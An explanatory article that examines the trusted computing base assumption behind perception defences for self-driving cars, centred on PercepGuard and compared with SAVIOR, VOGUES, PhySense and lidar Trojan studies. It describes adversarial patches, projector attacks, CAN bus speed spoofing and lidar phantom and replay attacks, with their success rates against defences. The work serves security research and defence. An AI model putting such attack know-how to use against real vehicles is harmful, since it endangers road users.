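# Trusted computing base assumptions in perception defences for autonomous vehicles

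## What is a trusted computing base, and what would make one tamper-proof?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or compromise can break a system's security policy, the rules about what the system must and must not allow. Parts outside the TCB can misbehave without breaking those rules. The idea comes from work on multi-user military computers in the 1970s and 1980s. In research on self-driving vehicles, it appears mostly as an assumption.

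A self-driving vehicle depends on perception, the software that finds objects in camera images and other sensor data and tracks them. Attackers can fool this software, for instance with a printed patch that makes it label a car as a person. Researchers have developed perception defences to detect or correct such false outputs. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), describe one called PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when an object's label does not fit the way the object moves. They assume that the vehicle, including PercepGuard, runs on a tamper-proof trusted computing base (TCB). The terms "tamper-proof" and "trusted computing base" each have a history that matters for how far this assumption can be relied on.

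### The reference monitor

The demand for a tamper-proof mechanism goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Existing protection kept outsiders away from the computer and its users, but it could not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account from writing a program to take over the operating system and read files above their clearance.

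Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor. A "reference" here is any attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and the monitor checks each one against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can change the checker can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
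- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

A commercial system of the time, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed all three. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs needed GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism doesn't solve the problem, because testers had already broken into it several times. With its supporting software, it also contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which was too many to analyse completely, and the software of a self-driving vehicle is far larger.

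"Tamper-proof" also meant something narrower in 1972 than it seems to mean now. Anderson assumed that physical security protected the machine, its storage and its terminals, that the system identified every user correctly, that nobody could interfere with communications, and that the hardware worked. The reference monitor therefore had to withstand hostile programs but not physical attack. Cars stand in streets and workshops, where people can reach the hardware, so a vehicle designer who uses the term has to find some replacement for that physical security.

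### From the Orange Book to PercepGuard

The US Department of Defense (1985) built these ideas into a standard for grading computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. A first version appeared in August 1983, and the standard is nicknamed the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

The Orange Book defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software. That is broader than Anderson's small checker. A TCB can be a compact security kernel or the entire computer, and the latter is roughly what happens when designers add security to an existing system. In an embedded system, where the policy concerns what an application does, the TCB includes both the application and the operating system beneath it. According to the list of changes in *DoD Standard 5200.28*, the 1985 revision added that several components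 can together form one TCB. Under the definition, correct enforcement also depends on the settings that administrators enter. In a vehicle, for example, if a calibration file gives the wrong mounting angle for a camera, even flawless software will calculate the wrong positions for pedestrians.

PercepGuard cites a later paper for the term. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the TCB as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. The paper also shows how to keep the TCB small. Suppose a computer fetches a digitally signed message from an untrusted server over an untrusted network. If the signature checks out, the message is still genuine. The server's storage and the network can therefore stay outside the TCB, which needs only the checking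 algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the keys.

The TCB can shrink only so far, though. Lampson and colleagues apply their theory to everything in their system except the encrypted channels and each machine's hardware and local operating system, which they assume to be trusted. The paper provides a good definition and a method for shrinking the TCB, but a claim that a vehicle is tamper-proof also needs evidence about the hardware from another source.

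### Trusted for what?

A component is trusted if the system's security relies on it, whether or not anyone has examined it. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that this reliance is justified. A brake controller with a known flaw is still trusted as long as the car relies on it to brake. Because the failure of a trusted component would undermine the system's security, a long list of trusted components is a weakness.

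It is hard to show that a system is trustworthy. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", the groups that organisations hired to break into their own systems, because a team that finds some flaws may miss others, and a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown. As of 1972, no known team had failed. Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle*, complain of a similar gap in modern practice, where designers trust key-management software that may rely on unverified open-source code. They want designers to state what they trust and then check the basis for that trust.

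A TCB also exists only relative to a policy. In an example from Lampson's *Security in Distributed Systems* (2005), the policy is that a network may make only outgoing web connections, and the TCB is the firewall that lets those connections through. If a car's entertainment unit stores a copy of the driver's phone contacts, the unit is in the TCB for the policy "the contacts stay private", and the brake controller is not. For the policy "the car brakes when it should and only then", the brake controller is in the TCB and the entertainment unit is not, provided that the unit cannot send a brake command, which is hard to ensure in many cars.

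For self-driving vehicles, the most important security policy concerns motion. Chattopadhyay and Lam call the resilience of the safety features the prime security objective. This could be expressed as a policy that the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates only on commands that its driving software computed from unaltered sensor data, and that these commands arrive in time. The first requirement is integrity, and the second is availability. Secrecy matters much less here, because a stranger who obtains the camera's view of a public road may invade someone's privacy but does not change how the car moves.

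This departs from the tradition that the vocabulary comes from. The Department of Defense put particular emphasis on preventing disclosure, and Lampson and colleagues set availability aside in a footnote. Their design aims to be "fail-secure", meaning that when an untrusted component fails, the system may refuse access it should have granted but never grants access it should have refused. That works for files, but a moving car has no equally safe way to refuse, because a missing brake command can be as deadly as a false one. A vehicle's TCB therefore has to include parts that could cause harm just by ceasing to work, such as a power supply or a network link.

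The usual remedy for a component that stops responding is a backup. *A Security Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Systems* explains that copying data and services makes them more available but also harder to protect, and that this conflict matters especially inside the TCB. For example, a backup driving computer that can take over after a failure is one more computer to protect, because it too can control the brakes.

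### Degrees of tamper resistance

Strictly, no attacker can alter a tamper-proof device, whatever their time, money and skill. Nobody can demonstrate this, and early documents used the term inconsistently. Anderson required a tamper-proof mechanism but two pages later asked for verification that it was "tamper resistant". The 1985 revision of the Orange Book made the same substitution in its documentation requirements, yet its introduction still refers to features that are "tamperproof under all circumstances". Engineers today distinguish four properties.

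| Term | Meaning | Example in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | No attacker can alter the device | None; this is an ideal |
| Tamper-resistant | Altering the device takes more skill, time or money than the expected attacker has | A security chip with a protective mesh over its circuits |
| Tamper-evident | Alteration leaves a trace that an inspector can find | A seal across the housing of the driving computer |
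| Tamper-responding | The device senses an attempt and reacts by itself | A chip that erases its keys when someone opens the casing |

"Tamper-proof" is an absolute claim, while tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response all have limits. Resistance means little unless the attacker is specified, because a chip that withstands a thief with a laptop for ten minutes may fail against a laboratory with a month. Tamper evidence, such as a seal, protects only if someone checks it before the car drives off. Tamper response, such as a chip erasing its keys, suits devices that keep secrets and can acceptably stop working. It suits a moving car less well, because a false alarm on a motorway could disable a function the car needs at that moment. When a perception paper assumes tamper-proof hardware, the closest a manufacturer can supply is hardware that resists a specified attacker.

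### The vehicle's computers

Chattopadhyay and Lam use "autonomous vehicle" for Level 3 and above on the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At these levels, the driving system monitors the road instead of the human. Such a vehicle has cameras and usually radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It also has simpler sensors, such as those for wheel speed and tyre pressure.

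One or more driving computers process the sensor data in stages. Detection finds objects in each camera frame, draws a box around each and labels it, for example as "car" or "person". Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame into a path. Sensor fusion combines data from the different sensors. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, and planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

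The driving computer applies the brakes through an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the many small computers that run the brakes, steering, doors and other functions. ECUs exchange short messages over shared wiring, most commonly the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. CAN's original design has no authentication, so a receiving ECU has no built-in way to tell which unit sent a message. Some vehicles also use the newer FlexRay standard.

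Vehicles also have connections to the outside. Chattopadhyay and Lam list radio links to other vehicles and roadside infrastructure, Bluetooth, maintenance access, and an internet connection that sends operating data to the manufacturer. On many vehicles, the manufacturer's update servers can also replace the driving computer's software, including the detector. The signature argument of Lampson and colleagues applies here. If the vehicle checks a signature on each update, the network and the server's disks can stay outside the TCB, but the signing key remains inside it, even if the key is kept on another continent. The same is true of the tools that built the update, because a compiler could insert a hidden "trap door" into otherwise sound code, as Anderson pointed out.

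### One frame, from lens to brake

Layouts differ between manufacturers, but camera data typically takes the following path. Light from a pedestrian passes through the lens to the image sensor, which turns it into numbers, often one row of pixels after another. Firmware in the camera sets the exposure. A cable carries the frame to the driving computer, where a receiver chip unpacks it and an image processor corrects colour and brightness before writing it to memory. A graphics processor or similar accelerator then runs the detection network, a large set of learned numbers called weights, on the frame.

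The detector outputs very little data. In the notation of Man and colleagues, a box is four numbers that give the position of its centre, its height and its width, and it carries the label "person". The later stages may not use the image again. The tracker links the box to earlier ones, and PercepGuard then compares the track with the label. Fusion, prediction and planning follow, and the planner chooses a deceleration. A control program converts that into a brake request, which travels over the in-vehicle network, often through a gateway between networks. The brake control unit receives the request, and its firmware sets the braking force.

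Almost everything on this path can alter the outcome. In order, the candidates are the lens and image sensor, the camera's firmware, the cable, the receiver chip, the image processor, the memory, the accelerator and its driver software, the network's weights, the program for each later stage, the gateway, the CAN bus with every unit attached to it, and the brake unit's firmware. Other candidates can affect more than one stage: the operating system, which can usually rewrite a program's data at any stage; the start-up code, which determines which operating system runs; the update mechanism, which can replace nearly all of the software; and calibration files, clocks and power supplies.

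An attacker's position on the path from camera to brakes also matters. Someone who controls the camera's firmware still has to get a false picture past the detector, the tracker and any defence, while someone who controls the brake unit can ignore all of them. A defence that reads boxes and labels in the middle of the path fails Anderson's requirement of constant invocation, and so is not a reference monitor for the brakes, because a brake message can reach the bus without passing through it.

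### Three places where an attack can enter

Man and colleagues sort attacks on perception into three domains, according to where the alteration happens. In the physical domain, the attacker changes the scene. For example, a sticker on a stop sign makes the software read a yield sign, a television on the back of a vehicle makes the car behind classify that vehicle as a person, or a projector casts the image of a person onto the road. In the perception domain, the attacker interferes with the sensing process. Published attacks shine light into the camera to create ghost objects, use sound waves to disturb its stabiliser, or exploit the row-by-row readout of the image sensor. In the digital domain, the attacker changes the sensor's output and can set any pixel to any value, so Man and colleagues rate this as the strongest threat.

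Other writers divide attacks into just two groups, according to the access an attacker needs. "Physical-domain" attacks come from outside the electronics and interfere with the scene or the signal reaching the sensor. "Digital-domain" attacks come from within and change code, model weights or images. Placing a sticker takes a few minutes beside a road, and a light source needs a clear view of the lens, but changing pixels in memory requires some access to the vehicle's own computers or wiring.

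A tamper-proof TCB would help only against attacks from inside the driving computer. If an attacker projects an image of a pedestrian, an unaltered computer will process the image as designed and may well brake. A perception defence can detect the projection, but it is also a program in the driving computer's memory, so an intruder who can change the pixels there may be able to change the defence's alarm too.

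## Why does a perception defence assume a trusted computing base?

PercepGuard is a short program that runs alongside the software it checks. Its steps show what an intruder on the same computer could change, and why its designers assumed there would be no such intruder.

### How PercepGuard works

Ordinary driving software predicts an object's track (its sequence of bounding boxes) and its class, such as "person", separately, so nothing checks whether the two are consistent. Man and colleagues observed that much about an object's class can be inferred from its track. A person's box is tall and thin and usually appears towards the side of the frame, because most pedestrians are on the pavement. The box of a car ahead is wider and tends to stay near the centre.

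PercepGuard learns these patterns with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. For each tracked object, the program works as follows:

1. It starts with a fixed initial summary and a frame count of zero.
2. When a new box arrives, it adds one to the count and updates the summary with the box's position, height and width.
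3. From the summary, it computes the most likely class, c′.
4. If the count has reached a set minimum and c′ differs from the detector's class c, it raises an alarm.

The program does not process the image, so it works the same way whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector. Its accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. However, their test videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of driving. The tests do not show that 0.17 seconds of movement is enough.

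### What the tests found

The PercepGuard paper uses two datasets. The first comes from BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos from the United States. It has 1,400 videos for training and 200 for testing, each 40 seconds long, with about 5,000 selected bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. The second comes from Carla, a driving simulator. It has 1,000 videos of 200 seconds each and also records the speeds of the vehicle and the objects around it. With no attack under way, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects in BDD100K and 8% in Carla.

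The simulated attacks tried to make the detector label a car as a person, which could cause the vehicle behind to brake hard on a motorway. The attack misclassification rate (AMR) is the share of targeted objects that the detector mislabels. The true positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of those mislabelled objects for which PercepGuard raises an alarm. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of all targeted objects that are mislabelled without an alarm:

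ASR = AMR × (1 − TPR)

Attackers who did not know about PercepGuard succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. An adaptive attacker also designs the patch to distort the bounding boxes, so that the track resembles a person's. With the largest patch, 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, the detector mislabelled 87.6% of the cars and PercepGuard detected 85.67% of those. The remaining mislabelled cars raised no alarm, which gives an attack success rate of 12.55% of all cars.

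The adaptive attack exploits an ambiguity in the tracks, which describe movement relative to a moving camera. A car that keeps its distance at 30 miles per hour and a pedestrian in front of a stopped car both barely move in the frame. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two further inputs, the vehicle's own velocity and its velocity relative to the object. The network can now detect the false label because a person could not stay just ahead of a car at 30 miles per hour. In Carla, the version with velocity detected 99.35% of the mislabelled objects, and the attack success rate was 0.6%.

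The team also recorded 45 videos in a car park and on a campus street. They displayed images of people, images of stop signs and adversarial patches on the back of a moving pickup truck, using either a 40-inch monitor or a projector in the following vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks. Both misses occurred at two miles per hour, which is a normal speed for a pedestrian. People drove both vehicles, and the team ran the software on the recordings afterwards.

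These road tests show that the method works with real cameras and light. They are weaker evidence of how it handles the strongest attack, because a 40-inch monitor matches only the smallest simulated patch, 20 by 20 pixels. Adaptive attacks with that patch succeeded 0.92% of the time in simulation, even without the velocity inputs.

### The assumption and the reasons for it

Man and colleagues assume "trusted/tamper-proof hardware, firmware, and software", which excludes attackers who break into the CAN bus or the operating system. They treat the vehicle's computers as trusted but offer no evidence that the computers are trustworthy, since showing that would be a separate research project.

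Their main reason is that an attacker inside the computer does not need to fool perception. They argue that anyone who can rewrite the camera's output may also be able to rewrite the detector's results or the vehicle's decisions. PercepGuard's own steps support this, because its learned parameters, its minimum frame count, the detector's class and the alarm are all values in memory, and an intruder who can overwrite them can disable the defence. The alarm is also vulnerable after it leaves the program. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) lists attackers who inject data onto a vehicle's internal buses to alter planned trajectories or disable alerts during critical manoeuvres.

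The argument is convincing for an intruder with full control, but many intruders have less control. PercepGuard could be useful against someone who has altered only the camera's firmware, because that person can supply false pixels while the detector, the tracker and PercepGuard all still work as designed. Man and colleagues say in a footnote that it can also detect digital attacks that make small changes across several frames. Yet they exclude all digital attacks, for a reason that applies only to the most powerful ones.

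A further reason is that other tools exist to handle internal attacks. Man and colleagues leave these attacks to intrusion detection systems, which watch a network or computer for signs of a break-in, and they cite one for in-vehicle networks that three of them helped to develop. This division makes sense because recognising a suspicious message takes different methods from recognising a suspicious track. However, a car that runs PercepGuard may not have an intrusion detection system. A detector that watches the CAN bus also cannot monitor the driving computer's memory, where an intruder might switch off PercepGuard. One that runs on the driving computer could monitor more, but the same intruder might switch it off too, so it would need a trusted computing base of its own.

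There is also a methodological reason for the assumption, which the paper does not state explicitly. If an intruder can rewrite the alarm, every software defence on that computer has a detection rate of zero. Testing against this attacker would therefore not show whether tracks can expose false labels. With this attacker excluded, the 0.6% is the success rate when the computer works as designed.

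That is a fair way to run an experiment if readers remember the condition. They may easily forget it, because the paper's abstract reports 99% detection against adaptive attacks without mentioning the trusted computing base. The methodological argument also does not justify excluding every internal attack, because tests against an attacker with partial control can be very informative, as the paper's experiments with compromised sensors show.

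### Why the speed signal matters

Man and colleagues used the Carla simulator to test the version with velocity inputs against adaptive attackers who could falsify data from more than one sensor. The lidar supplies the relative velocity, and the speed sensor supplies the vehicle's own velocity.

| Data the attacker controls | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
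| Camera and lidar | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Compromising the lidar makes little difference, because the network can estimate relative velocity from how quickly a box grows or shrinks. Compromising the speed sensor removes almost all of the benefit. With all three sensors compromised, the attack succeeds about twice as often as the 12.55% measured without velocity inputs, although the 12.55% comes from BDD100K. The velocity inputs make PercepGuard much stronger when the speed is genuine, but a false speed may make it weaker than it would be without them.

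Man and colleagues consider the attack on three sensors extremely difficult to carry out physically, because the attacker would need detailed knowledge of three systems and would have to synchronise three attacks precisely. Published attacks on speed sensors also require a device within a few centimetres of the vehicle. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead hack into the CAN bus remotely and alter the data there, but their threat model excludes this. PercepGuard would receive the same false speed whether it came from a device beside the wheel or was inserted on the network, but the threat model covers only the first case.

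The speed signal's exposure to attack depends on how it reaches the driving computer. In the road tests, the dashboard camera stamped a GPS speed on each frame, and the numbers were copied out by hand. The paper does not describe the connection in a production car. In many cars, the wheel sensors send their readings to the brake control unit, which broadcasts the speed on the CAN bus.

The paper does not test the consequences for such a car, so they are inferred here from this layout. An attacker who can send messages on the bus could report a false speed without touching the camera or the driving computer. Without authentication on the bus, the driving computer could not easily tell the message was false. Combined with a patch on the car ahead, the false speed could push the success rate towards 13.33%. The attacker would have to choose the speed well, because the experiment assumed an attacker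 who knew PercepGuard's parameters and timed everything exactly.

False speeds might also lead PercepGuard to dispute a correct label when there is no patch. If a car creeps towards a real pedestrian while the car's network reports 40 miles per hour, the pedestrian's track might look like that of a car ahead. The PercepGuard paper recommends that an alarm should warn the planning software of an anomaly instead of telling it to ignore the object, which would limit the damage.

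An attacker on the bus who can send a brake command might not bother to falsify the speed signal. That is possible in some cars. In others, a gateway between networks may block false brake commands but still let a false speed through. In those cars, access to the network is not enough to let an attacker brake the car directly, so the security of the speed signal matters to the defence.

### When the assumption can fail

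The published success rates apply only while the trusted computing base holds. To estimate the overall risk, let q be the chance that it is broken when an attack takes place, and let s be the attack success rate while it holds. Assume that an attacker who has broken it always succeeds. The total chance of success is then

q × 1 + (1 − q) × s = q + (1 − q)s

The table applies this to PercepGuard without velocity inputs (s = 12.55%) and with them (s = 0.6%).

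| q | Total success without velocity | Total success with velocity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.55% | 0.60% | 21 to 1 |
| 1% | 13.42% | 1.59% | 8 to 1 |
| 10% | 21.30% | 10.54% | 2 to 1 |

The values of q are illustrative, since Man and colleagues do not estimate it. The two values of s come from different datasets, BDD100K and Carla, so some of the gap between them may come from the data rather than the velocity inputs.

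The attacker's total success rate cannot fall below q. If q is 10%, the velocity inputs only halve the total rate, compared with a 21-fold reduction in the published rates. They are still worth having because they lower the total by nearly 11 percentage points, but once they are in place, further work on the perception defence achieves little. Reducing s from 0.6% to zero would lower the total from 10.54% to 10%, while reducing q from 10% to 1% would lower it to 1.59%.

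The formula treats q as a fixed property of the car, but attackers choose their route of attack based partly on the cost of equipment. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest patch would need a 120-inch outdoor monitor costing about $40,000. At night, a projector bright enough to get past PercepGuard from three metres away would cost about $13,000. In daylight, the attacker might need a model that sells for $375,000 used. The $180 projector in the road tests never got past PercepGuard.

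These prices help the defence, but they also make the vehicle's computers a more attractive target. Suppose an attacker must pick one route, and q now stands for the chance of successfully breaking into the computer. A sensible attacker picks the route with the higher chance of success, q or s. If q is 10%, adding the velocity inputs lowers the success rate only from 12.55% to 10%, because the attacker switches from the monitor to the computer. Man and colleagues do not estimate the cost of an intrusion. It may take a lot of expensive research, but the result might work on every car of the same model, while a monitor fools only the vehicles behind it.

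The value of s can also change while the computer remains intact. When Man and colleagues simulated a projector powerful enough to alter more than half of the image, PercepGuard without velocity inputs detected only 42.35% of the mislabelled objects. They report an attack success rate of 62.7% for this test, though their formula gives about 51%. With velocity inputs, PercepGuard detected 96.91% in the equivalent Carla test.

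*FlyTrap* (2025) tested the released PercepGuard model with a newer physical attack, which was even more successful. The attack targets systems that use a camera to follow a single target. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of the attacks on average, which is less than its 5% false alarm rate on harmless footage. PercepGuard was built for a different task, so this figure does not apply directly to cars, but it does show that a secure computer cannot guarantee a low s.

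### How other defences word the assumption

The idea that a perception defence needs a trusted computing base predates PercepGuard. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) checks a vehicle's sensors against the laws of motion. It predicts each reading from the vehicle's previous state and control commands, tracks the discrepancies over time, and raises an alarm when they become too large. The paper tests this method on a drone and a small model car. It focuses mainly on false signals from outside, such as sound waves that disturb a motion sensor, but notes that malware can inject false readings too.

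Quinonez and colleagues write that the check must be part of a trusted computing base to detect malware. They suggest running it in the operating system kernel or the firmware, which they assume the attacker cannot change. This is more useful to an engineer than PercepGuard's assumption because it specifies where the defence should run. They also exclude attackers who can falsify every sensor and actuator, since the method needs at least one combination that still reveals the anomaly. As with PercepGuard, later attacks succeeded without compromising the software. *Securing Platooning Vehicles* describes slow, persistent attacks on individual sensors that bypass their method, SAVIOR.

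*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later defence that all five PercepGuard researchers worked on, words the assumption differently. It looks for the parts that an object should have, such as a car's wheels or a person's head and limbs, and checks that they line up with the tracked box. This can expose an attack that moves the box away from the real object, which PercepGuard may miss if the false movement is plausible. The VOGUES threat model limits the attacker to manipulating what reaches the sensors, with no access to the victim system's hardware. In practice, this excludes the same attackers as PercepGuard's assumption, but it does not mention that the firmware and software must be sound as well.

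Muller and colleagues also test VOGUES against "digital-domain" attacks, which they use as a harder test than a real projector or patch because the attacks face no physical limits. VOGUES detected 99.49% of the digital attacks by attackers who were unaware of it. These tests still assume a trusted computing base, because the attacker changes only the images and VOGUES itself keeps running as designed. The detection rate therefore measures how well VOGUES copes with false pixels and doesn't cover an intruder who can alter VOGUES.

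*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) infers an object's class from its size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other objects, and it can correct a false label as well as detect one. The paper limits its study to an attacker who "can only introduce perturbations in the physical world", which implicitly assumes a trusted computing base, though the threat model does not mention one.

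PhySense depends on a trusted computing base to keep its processing on time as well as to protect the integrity of its data. In the first version, the processing steps took about 70 milliseconds in total, so Yu and colleagues divided the work between processor cores to keep up with the traffic. An intruder who slowed these tasks down could therefore make the corrections arrive too late, even if every correction was right. The trusted computing base for such a defence has to include whatever decides when its programs run.

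*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has the longest list of exclusions. It compares the visual features in the camera image with those expected from the vehicle's estimates of where it and other objects are. It excludes flaws in the vehicle's software and in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework for robots. It also excludes attacks on in-vehicle networks and communication protocols, hidden backdoors in neural networks, and leaks through side channels such as timing. The stated reason is that these attacks do not directly target the sensors. That is a reasonable way to define a research topic, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to think the excluded attacks are unlikely.

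Papers still word the trusted computing base assumption differently in 2026. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) presents a defence that compares an object's appearance with its motion. It assumes an attacker who knows the full design of both the detector and the defence but has "no control over the tracking pipeline". The defence therefore relies on that pipeline being secure. Even when it is, the best adaptive attack reduced the defence's correction rate for false labels from 92.1% to 72.4%.

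Two other defences focus on the camera. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) detects manipulated camera inputs by comparing the results of two different vision models. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector that runs outside the driving software and needs no access to its internal data. The detector could still run on the same computer as the driving software, and an intruder who took over that computer's operating system could then reach both.

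Much of this scoping comes from research on attacks. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), for instance, describes a camouflage pattern that makes a following vehicle misjudge the movement of the camouflaged car. The attacker uses no software exploits and does not break into the victim's system. This restriction makes an attack result more impressive, because the attacker manages with less access, but it makes a defence result weaker, because it leaves out attackers who have more. Muller and colleagues say they follow the threat model common to the attacks they defend against. This makes attacks and defences easy to compare, but it also carries over a limit that the attack researchers had no reason to question.

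*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) instead assumes that the attacker has already broken in and can alter data passing between the sensors, the perception models and the controls. The attacker cannot modify the hardware but can project false objects onto the road. Researchers could test a defence like PercepGuard against this kind of attacker, stating the limits of the intrusion in advance.

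### Attackers outside the threat model

In *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, Gruss argues that the usual defence of a narrow threat model, that every model simplifies, fails in security. When there is no adversary, a simplified model is safe to use if it is more pessimistic than reality. But an adversary can attack the system in a way the model leaves out. Gruss gives the example of Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Threat models commonly omit such attacks. When researchers report an attack that works, manufacturers sometimes reply that it is "not part of our threat model", but this does not stop the attack.

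Gruss also doubts that ignorance explains these gaps, since some threat models omit well-known attacks. He suggests that people often want to ignore the problem. This criticism does not quite fit PercepGuard, which names the CAN bus and the operating system as possible attack routes and explains how a hacked bus could supply false sensor data. It fits better when someone quotes the 99% detection rate as a measure of how secure a car is.

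The best reply to Gruss is that a vehicle needs several layers of defence, and nobody can design and test them all at once. A perfectly secure computer will still misread a good adversarial patch, so someone has to work on defences against patches. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of how physical systems withstand faults and attacks, lists several protections for autonomous vehicles, including consistency checks between sensors, redundant types of sensor, and monitoring of the network and the controllers. People who develop one of these layers have to make assumptions about the others.

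The most important layer also depends on the attack. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware inside a lidar sensor. It recommends first protecting the sensor's own software, then verifying that the sensor is running approved code, with later consistency checks as a secondary measure. Against a patch on the back of a truck, the consistency check would come first, because the sensor's software is working properly and the check can reveal the attack.

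Dividing the work is sound only if each layer provides what the next one assumes. Suppose the network has an intrusion detector that identifies which control unit sent each message. It would expose a foreign device imitating the brake control unit, but not the real unit if someone had altered its firmware to report a false speed. PercepGuard would then receive the false speed, because the perception researchers have left this case to intrusion detection and this detector does not cover it.

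Gruss proposes splitting a threat model into threats designers aim to defend against and threats they do not yet know how to handle. For PercepGuard, complete control of the driving computer would belong in the second group. The rest of the assumption could be broken into specific requirements: nobody has altered the program or its parameters, the boxes and labels come from the real tracker and detector, the speed is genuine and recent, the program runs on time, and its alarm reaches the planning software. An engineer can test each of these requirements, but not the claim that a whole vehicle is tamper-proof.

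## Are a vehicle's sensors inside or outside the trusted computing base?

Researchers disagree about whether a vehicle's sensors belong in the trusted computing base. The question matters for PercepGuard because it works best with a genuine speed reading, which comes from a sensor. Man and colleagues base their answer on the attacker's method. Their threat model covers false readings produced by physical means, but not the same readings produced by tampering with the electronics.

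*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts a sensor as part of the trusted computing base if an attacker who compromises that sensor alone can cause a safety-critical outcome, such as emergency braking on an empty road.

By this test, a sensor's status depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the other sensors can expose its errors or make up for them, the vehicle stays safe when that sensor fails, so the sensor is outside the TCB. Designers can therefore try to move a sensor out of the TCB, and experiments can show whether they succeeded.

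### An attacker inside one sensor

Hallyburton and colleagues consider an attacker who gets into a single camera or lidar through a remote connection, a malicious update or the supply chain. Hardware Trojans are a particular concern. A hardware Trojan is a small malicious change to a circuit that stays dormant until certain conditions trigger it, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. Carmakers often buy sensors from other companies, so someone could insert a Trojan during manufacture or delivery.

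This attacker sees only the compromised sensor's data packets. They know the packet format and the figures on the sensor's datasheet, but not where the sensor sits on the vehicle or which other sensors the vehicle has. They cannot reach the driving computer, and they must alter the data in real time.

The packet format limits them further. A spinning lidar sends out laser pulses at fixed angles and reports a distance for each. One common model, the Velodyne HDL-32E, needs about 175 packets for a full sweep. The driving computer can run four simple checks on them:

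- The sweep has no more points than the number of angles allows.
- It has at least a minimum number of points, since most pulses hit something.
- The packets arrive at regular intervals, apart from normal noise.
- If the lidar reports two reflections per pulse, the second is not closer than the first.

A sweep has to pass all four checks, which stop an attacker from adding points freely or changing the angles but don't test whether the distances are true. Similarly, an attacker targeting a camera can't change the size of the image but can change the brightness of every pixel.

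### Why the lidar mattered more than the camera

To compare the two sensors, Hallyburton and colleagues added random errors to the inputs of EagerMOT, a program that combines camera and lidar detections. Errors of about 100 pixels in the camera's bounding boxes barely affected tracking, but errors of about half a metre in the lidar's detections made tracking much worse, because the program relies on the lidar to place objects in three dimensions.

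They conclude that attacks on the camera alone have minimal effect on safety. The evidence is weaker than for their lidar results, because a real attacker would choose the most harmful errors instead of random ones, and the study does not report running a camera attack through to braking or a collision. The conclusion also applies only to vehicles with lidar. In a car that drives by camera alone, the camera would clearly be in the TCB.

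The team designed eight lidar attacks and tested five. One creates a phantom object, two replay earlier data forwards or backwards, one erases a real object, and one makes a real object seem nearer or farther. The first tests ran Baidu's driving software, Apollo, in the Carla simulator with both camera and lidar data. A phantom object made the simulated car brake hard on a clear road, and a backwards replay made it crash into a stopped car. Neither attack required knowledge of the scene.

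These tests show what false lidar data can do, but not how hard it is to get a Trojan into a lidar. The attack software altered packets on their way from the simulated sensor to Apollo. Hallyburton and colleagues did not use a physical lidar, because suitable models cost more than $30,000.

### Two attempts to rely less on the lidar

The team then proposed two countermeasures. The first is a monitor that watches for disagreement between the sensors. Tracking software commonly keeps a score for each object, the logarithm of the odds that it is real:

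L = log(P_T / P_F)

Here P_T is the probability that the object is real and P_F the probability that it is a false alarm. A detection that fits the object's expected path raises the score. When a sensor misses the object, the score changes by log(1 − P_D), where P_D is the chance that the sensor would detect a real object there. If P_D is 0.9, each miss by the camera lowers the score by about 2.3. Lidar detections of a smoothly moving phantom may raise its score by more than that in every frame, so the score keeps rising even though the camera never detects it. The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects the object if the scores differ too much.

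The monitor has trouble detecting when an attacker moves an object along the line of sight. A box in a camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, so the false lidar points still fall inside the box and the data from the two sensors appear consistent. To address this, the second countermeasure also estimates distances from the camera image. It tracks objects separately with each sensor, then combines the tracks.

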